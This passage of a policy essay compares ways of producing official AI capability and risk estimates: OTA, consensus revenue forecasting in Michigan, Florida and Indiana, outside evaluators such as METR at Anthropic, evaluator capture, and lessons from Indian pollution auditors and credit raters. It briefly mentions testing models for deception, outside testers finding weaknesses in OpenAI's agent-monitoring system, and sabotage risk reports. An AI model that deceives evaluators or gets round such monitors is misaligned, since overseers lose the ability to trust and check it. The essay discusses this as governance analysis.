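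GAO's covert testing costs far less than a second CAISI would, since anyone can open an account with a chatbot. But it cannot replace one, because covert testers have to wait until a product is on sale, which is too late to advise on whether to hold it back.

### The Office of Technology Assessment

Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in 1972 solely to judge new technologies, and the office operated from 1974 to 1995. At its peak it had about 140 employees and a budget of $22 million, according to Graves and Schuman (2020), in *Science, Technology, and Democracy*. Committee chairs, OTA's director or its board could request a study. The board had twelve legislators, split evenly between the parties, and the office produced some 750 reports, according to Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap*. OTA's staff set out the consequences of different policies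 and left the choice to Congress.

The most famous dispute involving the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) was over a capability estimate. President Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative was meant to shield the United States from nuclear missiles, partly with weapons in space. In 1984 OTA published a paper in which the physicist Ashton Carter, later a defence secretary, judged the prospect of a near-perfect defence too remote to base policy on. Defense Department officials wanted the paper withdrawn, but OTA worked for Congress rather than for them, and it stood by the paper.

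But OTA did work for Congress, and Congress closed it. Republicans took the House in the 1994 elections after promising to cut waste, and Speaker Newt Gingrich wanted to eliminate a legislative agency before making deeper cuts elsewhere. OTA took less than 1% of the legislative budget and had few defenders outside the committees. Some Republicans also resented its work on missile defence and thought its staff leaned left, but Graves and Schuman consider the symbolic saving much more important. A witness from the conservative Heritage Foundation told Congress that OTA did "good work and useful work" but argued for abolishing it. An attempt to move its functions to the Congressional Research Service nearly succeeded.

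Reporting to Congress thus protected OTA from the Pentagon, but not from Congress itself. CBO has been safer, probably because Congress needs its cost estimates for ordinary business. Legislators could ignore an OTA report without holding up a bill. An AI office would be harder to abolish if a regular decision depended on its work, such as which models federal agencies may buy.

GAO took over part of OTA's role. In 2019 it set up a science and technology team, which has grown from 49 people to more than 100. Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, told Transformer that the team was "better than nothing" but not a full replacement. Graves and Schuman would keep most technology assessment at GAO, focused on federal programmes and spending, and add a small Technology Assessment Service to look further ahead. They hope a separate service would avoid GAO's bureaucracy and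 examine emerging technologies sooner.

Speed would matter more than it did in the 1980s. OTA's assessments took 18 months on average, and an AI study that slow would describe models that developers had since replaced several times. Faster work is possible, since Germany's equivalent of OTA, which still operates, released a study of generative AI about six months after ChatGPT's launch.

Zach Graves now puts the cost of a modern OTA at close to $100 million a year, ten times CAISSI's regular budget. Most of that would presumably go to subjects other than AI. A revived OTA would not need to build a testing laboratory, since its predecessor mainly reviewed evidence and brought experts together. It could make its own risk estimates from CAISSI's test scores. This would require fewer scarce engineers and give Congress a second opinion where judgement matters most. But if CAISSI's scores were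 too low, both offices would start from the same error.

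## The case for several estimators and one agreed figure

When rival offices make separate estimates, a government can end up with two figures and no way to choose between them. Many American states avoid this in budgeting by having rival offices forecast revenue separately and then agree on one number, a process called consensus revenue estimating.

*Improving State Revenue Forecasting*, from the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, counted 28 states using consensus revenue forecasting in 2014, up from 23 in 1997. The law required it in 24 of the 28. The state budget officers' association counted 25 states in 2015, according to the Tax Policy Center, and *Revenue Forecasting Practices* (Franklin 2017) counted 28. The totals probably depend on how formal the process has to be. In North Carolina, for example, the lead economists of the executive and legislative branches simply meet and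 agree on an estimate.

### How Michigan agrees on a number

The Michigan Legislature, in *The Management and Budget Act* (1984), gave the job to a conference of three principals: the state treasurer or budget director, who works for the governor, and the directors of the Senate Fiscal Agency and the House Fiscal Agency, which work for the two chambers. They meet in the second week of January and the third week of May. According to the State of Michigan's *Consensus Revenue Estimating Conference* (2025), the governor's budget proposal starts from the January forecast, and the May meeting updates that forecast before the budget becomes final.

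Each principal brings a full forecast by their own staff, covering economic growth, the main taxes and the state's two big funds (the general fund and the School Aid Fund). Outside economists also present their views. The May meeting comes after income tax returns are due, so the staff have fresh evidence. In 2026 they also had to account for fuel prices, which had risen by about a dollar a gallon since January. Under a 2025 law, the increase meant moving an extra $156 million from the general fund to schools in fiscal 2027.

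*Economic and Revenue Forecasts* (Zin, Bussis and Gielczyk, 2026) puts the three agencies' estimates side by side for the principals. The last column of the table gives the figures the principals agreed on that day, taken from the State of Michigan's *Administration, Fiscal Agencies Reach Consensus on Revenue Estimates* (2026).

| Michigan revenue, both funds, May 2026 ($ billion) | Senate agency | House agency | Treasury | Agreed |
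|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 2026 | 33.61 | 33.77 | 33.41 | 33.58 |
| Fiscal 2027 | 33.71 | 34.18 | 33.71 | 33.82 |
| Fiscal 2028 | 34.47 | 35.08 | 34.51 | 34.62 |

The House agency was the most optimistic for every year. For fiscal 2027, whose budget was then under negotiation, its estimate was $478 million above the other two. More than half of the gap came from sales and use taxes, where the House agency expected $13.07 billion and the Senate agency $12.79 billion. A breakdown like this shows the principals which assumption to argue about. They settled slightly below the average of the three estimates.

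The principals have to agree on both the economic and revenue forecasts for the current year and the next two. In May they also forecast spending on Medicaid, the health programme for people with low incomes. They assume current law will stay in force, which keeps proposed tax cuts out of the discussion. The Michigan Legislature requires the decision to be unanimous, the sessions to be public, and the work to take no more than five days unless all three principals extend it. The procedure has no fallback if they fail to agree, whereas New York, for example, uses the governor's forecast.

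### Florida and Indiana

Florida has ten conferences, on subjects including the economy, school enrolment, prisons and Medicaid. Each has four principals, from the governor's office, the Senate, the House and the legislature's forecasting office, the Florida Office of Economic and Demographic Research. Each principal has a veto. The conferences build on one another. The principals adopt a national economic forecast, then a forecast for Florida's economy, and then use both to estimate revenue. State agencies must use the results. The legislature doesn't have to, but it has used them consistently since 1970.

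Indiana relies on a six-member technical committee for its revenue estimates. Each party's caucus in each chamber appoints one member, and the other two come from the State Budget Agency and a university. The committee meets every December, and again in April when the legislature is about to pass a two-year budget, according to CSG Midwest's *How states adopt revenue estimates* (2021).

Indiana's members have to agree on the equations as well as the forecast, and the Indiana State Budget Agency's *Methodology and Technical Documentation* (2025) prints the equations. For example, in the sales tax equation, a 1% rise in household income goes with a rise of about 0.83% in taxable sales. Anyone who doubts the forecast can therefore challenge a particular assumption. But a mistake in an equation affects the only forecast there is. Michigan's three agencies work separately until the last step,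 so one of them might catch another's mistake.

### Why acceptance matters

Researchers have not settled whether consensus makes forecasts more accurate, so the argument for it is mostly about whether people will use the forecast.

Mikesell and Ross argue in *State Revenue Forecasts and Political Acceptance* (2014) that a forecast's accuracy is irrelevant if the people writing the budget don't treat the forecast as a limit on spending. Suppose one office's forecasts are wrong by 2% on average, but the governor replaces them with figures that are 6% too high. Forecasts that are wrong by 3% on average but that both parties respect would be better for the state's finances.

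Although many experts want to take politics out of forecasting altogether, Mikesell and Ross studied several decades of Indiana budgets and concluded that the political side of the process had helped, because it led legislators to accept the result. They also found that simple mechanical rules would have been less accurate than the committee over the same period, and would have made errors in recessions that politicians could easily have used as a reason to ignore the rules.

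Indiana's legislators faced a hard test of this in April 2025, when the committee cut its revenue forecast by $2.37 billion over three years. In Indiana House Democrats' *Porter comments on revenue forecast* (2025), Gregory Porter said he was thankful for a nonpartisan forecast "because we can focus solely on the numbers", although as a Democrat in a Republican-controlled legislature he might have been expected to call the cut a pretext for lower spending.

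The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities calls competing forecasts by the governor and legislature "a recipe for gridlock and political infighting". In 2009, Connecticut's Republican governor and Democratic legislature took weeks to agree on how much revenue to expect. The state adopted a consensus process later that year, and the centre reported in 2014 that the disputes had stopped.

In New Jersey, by contrast, the governor had the power to choose the official revenue forecast. His forecasts for 2012 and 2013 were well above those of the legislature's staff, and the revenue he predicted did not arrive. The state filled the gap with one-off measures, such as postponing payments, that led to large shortfalls later. The disagreement did not cause gridlock, and the staff's lower forecasts were a useful warning, but the governor was free to ignore them. Under a unanimity rule, he would have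 had to persuade the legislature's forecasters or lower his figure.

It is less clear how often rival forecasts cause trouble. Franklin found no evidence of disputes over revenue estimates in the states' budgets for fiscal 2015 to 2017, although 13 states had separate forecasts. Franklin acknowledges that those may just have been quiet years.

### What agreement does to a budget fight

Two sides that accept the same revenue figure can still disagree about what to do with the money. Michigan's principals agreed on their figures on May 15, 2026, and the state then faced a gap of more than $1 billion between revenue and costs. The Republican House and Democratic Senate argued over taxes on luxury services and online gambling, cuts to services, and withdrawals from the state's "rainy day" fund. In the end they relied on "efficiencies" and money from sources such as the School Aid Fund, according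 to Michigan Public's *Legislature adopts lean budget with no new taxes* (2026).

Michigan's legislators missed their July 1 budget deadline even though they had an agreed revenue figure. A school lobbyist complained in Michigan Public's *Legislature again misses July 1 budget deadline, will keep trying July 2* (2026) that they had had the final number for six weeks.

The year before, the two sides had used different versions of the forecast. The Senate passed its budget in mid-May 2025 using the January figures, which the principals later revised downward. Michigan Public (2025) reported that the Republican House speaker accused Democrats of spending "billions more than we have". That budget fight ended in a short government shutdown, according to News From The States (2026).

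A unanimity rule can also move the fight into the conference. In Louisiana, the House speaker and the Senate president sit on the conference alongside the governor's budget adviser and a university economist. From November 2018, House Republican leaders blocked a higher forecast that nonpartisan state economists had recommended, which kept the previous June's lower figure in force. The Associated Press (2019) reported that Speaker Taylor Barras gave way after five months and accepted the lower of two new estimates, leaving only the question of where to spend the extra money. The conference deadlocked again in January 2020, by three votes to one (Associated Press, 2020).

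Barras said he wanted more data, and the governor's office said he was playing politics. Either way, the rule let him limit spending without winning a vote on it. Florida gives its vetoes to professional staff, who have less to gain from using them this way.

### A conference on AI capabilities

The equivalent in AI would be a conference of named agencies that issues one capability statement on fixed dates. In the United States, the principals could be CAISI, the NSA and GAO. Including GAO would matter a great deal because the other two answer to the president, and a consensus between them alone would be like a Michigan conference made up entirely of the governor's staff.

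Each agency would test the same list of models and bring its own results. They would then agree on answers to specific questions, such as whether a model can break into a small company's network without human help. They would also need a fixed set of testing conditions, as a counterpart to the assumption that current law stays in force. These would cover the tools and computing power the model gets and whether its safeguards are on. Otherwise the agencies could disagree just because one had tried harder.

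Florida's sequence would be worth copying. The first conference would agree on a statement of what the models can do. A second, including people who know about criminals and hospital networks, would use that statement to estimate the risks. A dispute about the number of attackers would then not delay agreement on a test result.

Officials could then spend their time deciding whether to restrict a model or which networks to repair first, and no department could quote whichever score suited it. But a capability statement would have less natural authority than a revenue forecast. States that must balance their budgets need a revenue figure every year, so even legislators who dislike the forecast have a reason to agree on a figure. Few AI decisions depend on an official estimate in this way, apart from the NSA's designation of covered frontier models. Tying federal purchases of AI to the statement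 would give it more weight.

Deadlock would also be more dangerous. If the agencies failed to agree, the last statement would presumably stand, as Louisiana's old forecast did. Because models improve quickly, an old statement would tend to understate what they can do, so a principal who wanted AI to look less dangerous could simply refuse to agree. Frequent meetings would help with ordinary delays but wouldn't prevent such a refusal. Michigan's rule that any principal can call an extra conference would be useful whenever a developer released a much stronger model.

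### The International AI Safety Report

The closest existing example is the *International AI Safety Report*, whose second edition Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) published in February. Governments at the 2023 AI summit at Bletchley Park asked for the series. The British government commissioned this edition, according to IISD's *Expert report identifies AI risks, recommends solutions*, and UK AISI and Mila, a research institute in Quebec, provide its secretariat.

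More than 30 people wrote the report under Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal. Outside specialists reviewed the early drafts. The writers then sent a combined draft to senior researchers, companies, civil society groups, and an advisory panel with one nominee each from 29 countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN. China nominated a member, but the United States did not. Industry reviewers included OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, whose models the report covers.

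The report's process for handling disagreements is very different from Michigan's. The panel gives only technical feedback, and the writers use reviewers' comments "where appropriate". No country has a veto, and Bengio has final responsibility. This prevents deadlock, but it means no government has agreed to the report's contents. According to a disclaimer, the report does not necessarily represent the views of Bengio, any individual writer or adviser, or the governments that supported it. In budget terms, it resembles a respected outside forecast more than a consensus forecast.

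The report gives some measurements. For example, it says that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from under 10 minutes a year earlier. Its forecasts are much less definite. The summary says that progress up to 2030 could slow or plateau, continue at its current rate or accelerate dramatically, and it gives no odds for any of these. On biological weapons, the report says that several companies added safeguards because their tests "could not rule out" meaningful help to novices. That statement does not give the probability of an attack. The report also makes no policy recommendations.

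Most of its readers could probably accept those statements, but an official deciding how much to spend on defences would get little help from them. Modest preparations might be enough if the chance of dramatic acceleration is 5%, but they would clearly be inadequate if it is 50%.

Estimates also need frequent updating. By December 2026, leading models often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, so the half-hour figure was badly out of date after ten months. Bengio's team issued two shorter updates between the first and second editions, the second in November 2025, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Second key update* (2025). An official conference would need to meet at least that often.

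### What an agreed figure can hide

People who have to agree on a figure may choose one because everyone accepts it, even if it isn't the best estimate. Franklin reports that Virginia, despite its consensus process, used an inaccurate forecast to get access to $705 million from its rainy day fund. Agreement between the branches is a weak safeguard when both would prefer the same inaccurate forecast.

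Compromise works especially badly for capability scores. Suppose one agency gets a model to solve 20% of a set of hacking tasks and another gets it to solve 60%. An agreed score of 40% would describe neither result. If the second agency's test was sound, the model can solve 60%, and the first agency failed to bring out its best performance. The conference should check the higher score for errors and adopt it if it holds up.

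Averaging makes more sense for risk estimates, where nobody can run a test to find the answer. But it rewards exaggeration. If three agencies know that the conference will average their figures, one that wants the result to be 1 percentage point lower can submit an estimate 3 points below its real one.

An average can also hide a serious disagreement. Suppose three agencies put the chance of a major AI-assisted attack within a year at 2%, 5% and 20%. Their average is 9%, which none of them believes. It would be much more useful to publish all three figures with the reasons for them, and to use the 9% only where a rule requires a single number. American intelligence agencies do something similar when they record dissents in a joint estimate.

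Michigan's practice shows that an agreed figure need not hide the separate ones. The law requires working papers that compare the alternatives where a comparison is warranted, and the public can see each agency's forecast. An AI conference could also publish test scores, prompts and scoring methods, as long as it kept dangerous details secret. The NSA's contribution would be the hardest to publish, so congressional staff with security clearances would have to check it.

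Even a published range can be too narrow, because forecasters who use the same evidence tend to make the same mistakes. Michigan's highest and lowest estimates for fiscal 2027 were only about 1.4% apart, but all three agencies were looking at the same tax receipts. When Indiana's committee made its large cut in April 2025, legislators of both parties accepted the new figure and wrote a tight two-year budget around it. In December, the committee raised its forecast by about $2.4 billion, according to the City-County Observer's *New forecast shows big growth in Indiana surplus*. A conference can guard against this by basing its range partly on the size of its past errors, but an AI conference could not do that until it had a few years of forecasts to check.

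## The case for outside evaluators, and the problem of capture

A government could also leave most of the testing to people it does not employ. Several private groups already do this work. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, studies what AI systems can do by themselves and whether they speed up AI research. Apollo Research, a safety lab, tests models for deception. Epoch AI, a research group, tracks progress by combining many benchmarks into one index. Big consulting firms have also entered the field. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) names Accenture as an outside evaluator.

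The simplest argument for using these groups is that federal salary limits do not apply to a nonprofit or an audit firm, which can pay whatever it can raise. Outsiders can also work quickly. METR's staff began a study of Anthropic in August 2026 and published it in early November, whereas GAO ran its covert chatbot tests in the spring and released the results in November. Outsiders can also bring expertise. Testers from METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks inside OpenAI and found weaknesses in the system that monitors the company's own AI agents, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Finally, a president can tell CAISI to stop publishing reports but has no such authority over a nonprofit.

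Outside evaluators have some of the same problems as a government office. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) reports that METR has about 35 employees. That makes it hardly bigger than CAISI, and it recruits from the same small pool of experts. Most private groups also lack the classified information about foreign hackers that a risk estimate may need.

Some outside work requires no access. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the published safety policies of twelve AI companies against 65 criteria drawn partly from aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic got the highest score, 34%, and the median was 18%. Seven companies scored zero on internal audit. No company could have stopped this study, since it used only public documents. But that also means it measures only what companies promise, and a company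 with a vague policy might be careful in practice.

### Licensed and unlicensed evaluators

Under a licensing scheme, the government decides who is competent to evaluate AI developers, and only approved bodies may do it. The draft Great American AI Act takes this approach, and the FRONTIER Act also has provisions on audits.

Anthropic has circulated a different plan in Congress. Politico published the confidential draft in October 2026, and The Next Web described it in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). Under the draft, evaluators would not need a licence, and the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The draft would also override some state laws, but Anthropic called the wording of that provision "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. Safety advocates considered the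 draft weaker than the main bill already before Congress.

There is a reasonable case for not licensing evaluators. Testing methods change quickly, and an office with 20 to 30 staff could take a long time to approve new evaluators. Strict requirements might also favour big audit firms over small research groups that know more about AI. However, without licensing, nothing stops a developer from hiring an incompetent evaluator and presenting the result as an independent assessment.

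Mingyan Liu's proposal to use federally funded research centres would avoid a market for assessors. The Defense Department would designate the assessors, and their sponsoring agreements already restrict work for anyone else, as the Federation of American Scientists paper points out. A developer therefore could not win them over by promising a future contract.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's 2026 study of Anthropic is the most detailed recent example of what outsiders can learn inside an AI company. METR wanted to know how much AI was speeding up the company's research. If models help build their successors, new capabilities could arrive faster than governments can test for them.

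Bot Mutiny reported that METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time researchers inside Anthropic between August 12 and October 29. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined data on staffing, computing power and the company's internal use of AI. Anthropic also gave them training metrics, benchmark scores for unreleased models, and forecasts for a future model, according to a METR statement quoted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Brinsa (2026) noted in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the team did not try the unreleased models or ask to.

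Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They said they would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

The public evidence for this comes mainly from Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's index. METR compared how fast Anthropic's models had gained points on the index before and after October 2025:

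$$\text{acceleration}=\frac{\text{points gained per year after October 2025}}{\text{points gained per year before}}\approx 1.9$$

At that rate, Anthropic makes almost as much progress in one year as it used to make in two. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, but it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other ways of analysing the benchmarks gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and the figure fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, or that its models might be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

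Mowshowitz reports that adding unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. Without them, an observer could still argue that progress had jumped once, with Mythos Preview, and then continued at its old pace.

METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. If Anthropic is improving its models twice as fast as before, it would be improving them about 1.2 times as fast without AI's help. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. In informal polls, Anthropic's own staff said the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their work. METR sensibly gave these polls little weight, because a researcher who sets up an experiment in an hour may still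 have to wait for the training run.

Readers can't check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence its staff had found most informative. The missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. Anthropic's stated reason was that these confidential details might help its competitors move faster. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and accepted that the redactions made them harder to check.

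Anthropic's reason for the redactions is plausible, since a rival would learn something from knowing which research methods had worked. But Anthropic alone decided what to remove, and the same material would help outsiders judge how close the company is to automating its research. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether its own findings depended on that material.

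METR also compared the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor ...". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below 2, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, though it considered a figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. According to Brinsa, METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The public statement was accurate for that indicator, but it hid how close the acceleration was to 2.

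The line mattered because Anthropic's safety policy includes an early-warning threshold for accelerated research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had crossed the threshold. On November 10, five days after the review, Anthropic announced in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold. It said it had based this on expected progress rather than observations of current models, so METR's criticism may not have been the reason.

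METR (2026) had also criticized Anthropic's February report, agreeing that the risk was very low but calling the evidence inadequate. The company had relied on a small staff survey and had counted one missing answer as a "no". In both cases, an outsider with access to private material corrected the company's account of its own evidence, which would be difficult for anyone working only from published reports.

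### How evaluators become dependent

An evaluator is captured when it depends on the industry it assesses, most obviously for money. METR took no payment from Anthropic, but it accepted free use of the company's models, mostly for data analysis. Gyges objects that this access is worth a lot of money, since selling it is Anthropic's main business. Gyges also traces $10 million of METR's recent funding through a RAND Corporation programme to Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic organisation whose main funders have invested in Anthropic.

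None of that shows that anyone altered a finding, and METR was willing to criticise Anthropic in public. But the headline result is weak evidence of independence, because a company preparing to sell shares may be happy for investors to read that its products are improving twice as fast.

Access is probably the stronger form of dependence. Anthropic could refuse individual requests, and midway through the study it dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety. METR acknowledged that it might lose access in the future if it criticised redactions. Anthropic now gives six METR employees company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). That should help them learn more, but it also gives METR more to lose. In its 2025 pilot review of an Anthropic risk report, METR worked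 from both redacted and unredacted drafts, according to its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). METR said afterwards that its verification practices would not hold up against a developer trying to game the review.

Staff can also have ties to the companies they assess. One member of METR's team had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer. METR disclosed this, and a colleague with no such conflict reviewed that person's work. METR has also disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would have to withdraw from an audit.

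Official estimators don't depend on developers' money, but they have most of the other problems. American testers could earn far more at the companies they assess. They also rely on developers to submit models voluntarily, including under Executive Order 14409, so an official who antagonizes the industry may see fewer models. The EU AI Office is better placed, because the Commission can demand access. Governments also withhold information themselves, as the American administration did when it kept its testing framework secret.

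A government that uses METR to check its own testers would get less independence than it might expect. METR belongs to a consortium run by NIST, which houses the American testing centre. It also works with UK AISI and gives technical help to the EU AI Office. These ties spread knowledge between the groups, but they could also spread mistaken beliefs.

### The OpenAI dismissals

Evaluators also rely on employees who will talk to them frankly. On October 9, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The company cited a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that they broke policies on handling sensitive information. It said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

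The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests ahead of safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, and replied that talking to METR was part of the job. The Associated Press reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) that the three said in a letter they feared communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

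Without the investigation's evidence, outsiders cannot tell which account is right. A company needs rules about sharing confidential information, even with a trusted evaluator, but employees who are unsure what they may tell METR will probably now tell it less. A law on outside evaluation could reduce this uncertainty by protecting employees who give relevant information to an approved evaluator, which is one advantage of having a list of approved evaluators.

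Another remedy is to let more people review evidence that is withheld from the public. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) proposes rules for papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Researchers would have to publish their evidence if that were safe, show it to a confidential panel if it were not, or weaken their claims if they could do neither. By that standard, METR's conclusions about Anthropic would be more credible if a second qualified group reviewed the redacted material. Mowshowitz suggests that Congress should obtain the full report, by subpoena if necessary.

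### An experiment with pollution auditors

The best evidence on how to make outside evaluators more honest comes from factories in India. In 1996, the state of Gujarat introduced environmental audits for heavily polluting plants. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor. The state certified the auditors, re-examined them every two years, and barred them from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row. It could also decertify auditors who filed inaccurate reports.

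These safeguards worked badly. Plants and auditors said an audit report could cost as little as $200–300. Auditors often charged less than it cost to take the measurements, so some were presumably making the numbers up.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested an alternative with the state's pollution regulator. Their two-year experiment covered 473 plants. They randomly chose half the plants in each of two regions for a new system, and the others continued to choose and pay their own auditors. The new system had four parts:

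- Each plant had to use an auditor picked at random.
- A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee that covered the cost of measuring.
- Independent technicians repeated a random 20% of the readings, without warning.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit. The new system cut this by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Plants also reduced their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, with most of the reduction at the dirtiest plants. Auditors who worked under both systems at the same time reported more truthfully under the new one. This suggests that changing the incentives mattered more than finding more honest auditors.

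A simple model shows why the checks could matter so much. Suppose a false report brings an auditor extra business worth $B$, there is a probability $q$ of getting caught, and getting caught costs $L$. Honesty pays when

$$qL>B.$$

With a 20% chance of detection, a penalty deters only if it is more than five times the gain. If nobody repeats the readings, the chance of detection is close to zero, and even the threat of losing a licence does little to deter.

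Duflo and colleagues introduced the four parts together, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. They also caution that the results may not apply to other industries. A capability score is fairly similar to a pollution reading, since a second team can rerun a hacking test on the same model. A second team can't recheck an estimate that criminals have a 5% chance of shutting down a hospital in the same way, so auditors of AI risk would be harder to keep honest.

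Gujarat's experience suggests that the argument in Congress over licensing evaluators leaves out part of the problem. A licence can exclude incompetent evaluators, but Gujarat's auditors had licences and many still filed false reports. It matters at least as much who chooses the evaluator, who pays, and whether anyone repeats the work.

| Arrangement | Who chooses the evaluator | Who pays | Who checks the work |
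|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat, old system | The plant | The plant | The regulator, rarely |
| Gujarat, experiment | Random assignment | A central fund | Technicians, for 20% of readings |
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic and METR, by agreement | METR's donors; Anthropic gives free use of its models | METR colleagues; the public sees only part of the evidence |
| Liu's research centres | The Defense Department | The government | Federal agencies |

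Random assignment would be harder in AI because so few groups are qualified. If only three could do the job, each would soon get to know every major developer. Developers could still pay a compulsory fee into a central fund, and government testers could still rerun a sample of the evaluators' tests.

### What a third credit-rating agency did

The credit-rating industry suggests that having several evaluators compete may not protect against capture. Rating agencies judge how likely a company is to repay its bonds, and the company being rated normally pays the fee. Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P) long dominated the business. Fitch's share of bond ratings in a typical industry then rose from less than a tenth in 1997 to about a third by 2007.

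Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, examined whether the quality of Moody's and S&P's ratings changed more in industries where Fitch's share had grown more. Between 1995–2000 and 2001–2006, Fitch's average share rose from 17% to 42% in real estate, but only from 12% to 15% in air, water, truck and pipeline transport.

Moody's and S&P gave higher ratings where competition from Fitch increased, and their ratings matched the market's view of the bonds less closely. S&P's ratings also became worse at predicting default. Where Fitch had a small market share, companies with a low ("speculative") rating were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as companies with a higher ("investment grade") rating, compared with only 2.2 times where Fitch had a large share. A ratio of 1 would mean that companies in the two categories were equally likely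 to default.

Fitch's market share was not randomly assigned across industries, so something else might explain the pattern. Becker and Milbourn ruled out several possibilities. Fitch's share was unrelated to growth in borrowing or to measures of profitability, for instance. Financial accounts also predicted defaults as well in industries where Fitch was strong as in others, so defaults there don't seem to have been harder to foresee.

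Later researchers have challenged the finding. *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (2015) re-examined the corporate bond market and found no relation between Fitch's share and the level of ratings after controlling for unobserved differences between industries. A study of government debt, *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality*, found that competition weakened any tendency to inflate ratings to win market share. The harm from competition is therefore much less certain than the 7.7 and 2.2 figures suggest.

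One of Becker and Milbourn's preferred explanations is reputation. An agency that expects large future profits has a lot to lose from a reputation for bad ratings. A new competitor reduces those profits, so it lowers $L$ in the inequality above, while the fee for pleasing a client remains. Defaults are also rare and can come years after a rating, which keeps $q$ low. But a monopoly can damage quality too, because unhappy users can't switch to another agency.

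Together with the Gujarat experiment, this suggests that it matters what evaluators compete for. If developers can choose their evaluators, a lenient one may win more business, so licensing a dozen audit firms could make evaluators' judgements worse. Evaluators compete on accuracy when someone else chooses them and later tests can expose their mistakes.

For AI, a government could assign two groups to the same model, pay both from a central fund, and publish how their findings held up after the public had used the model for a few months. A group that missed an important capability would be less likely to get the next contract. The government would have to penalise false alarms as well, or evaluators would learn to call every model dangerous. It would also need legal power to make developers give both groups access, because a developer could otherwise still choose its evaluator by refusing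 to admit the other.

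## Whether a second estimate improves accuracy: evidence from budget forecasts

The average of two estimates usually has a smaller error than a single estimate, because one office may estimate too high when the other estimates too low. The benefit shrinks when the offices tend to make the same mistakes, known as correlated error.

Suppose $n$ offices estimate the same quantity. Each is right on average, each has a typical error of $s$ (so its error variance is $s^2$), and any two offices' errors have a correlation of $r$. The variance of the summed errors has $n$ terms of $s^2$, one for each office, and $n(n-1)$ terms of $rs^2$, which come from the pairs. Averaging divides the total by $n^2$:

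$$\text{variance of the average}=\frac{ns^2+n(n-1)rs^2}{n^2}=\frac{s^2\,(1+(n-1)r)}{n}$$

The table applies the formula to offices that each have a typical error of 10.

| Correlation between errors | Two offices | Three offices | Ten offices | Unlimited offices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.1 | 5.8 | 3.2 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 8.7 | 8.2 | 7.4 | 7.1 |
| 0.8 | 9.5 | 9.3 | 9.1 | 8.9 |

If the offices' errors have a correlation of 0.8, averaging two offices' estimates reduces the typical error only from 10 to 9.5. Adding more offices cannot reduce it below 8.9, and even a hundred would be less accurate than two offices with unrelated errors.

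An official who sees only the estimates could easily be misled, because two offices whose errors are correlated agree more closely than two whose errors are unrelated, even though their average is less accurate. The typical gap between two offices' estimates is $s\sqrt{2(1-r)}$, which is 14.1 if their errors are unrelated and 6.3 if the correlation is 0.8.

The formula also assumes that the offices are equally accurate. If their errors are uncorrelated, a simple average is more accurate than the better office's estimate as long as the worse office's typical error is less than about 1.7 times as large. At a correlation of 0.8, that limit falls to about 1.1, so if the second office's typical error is 15% larger than the first's, the average is less accurate than the first office's estimate alone. A government could give the better office more weight, but it would have to know which office was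 better.

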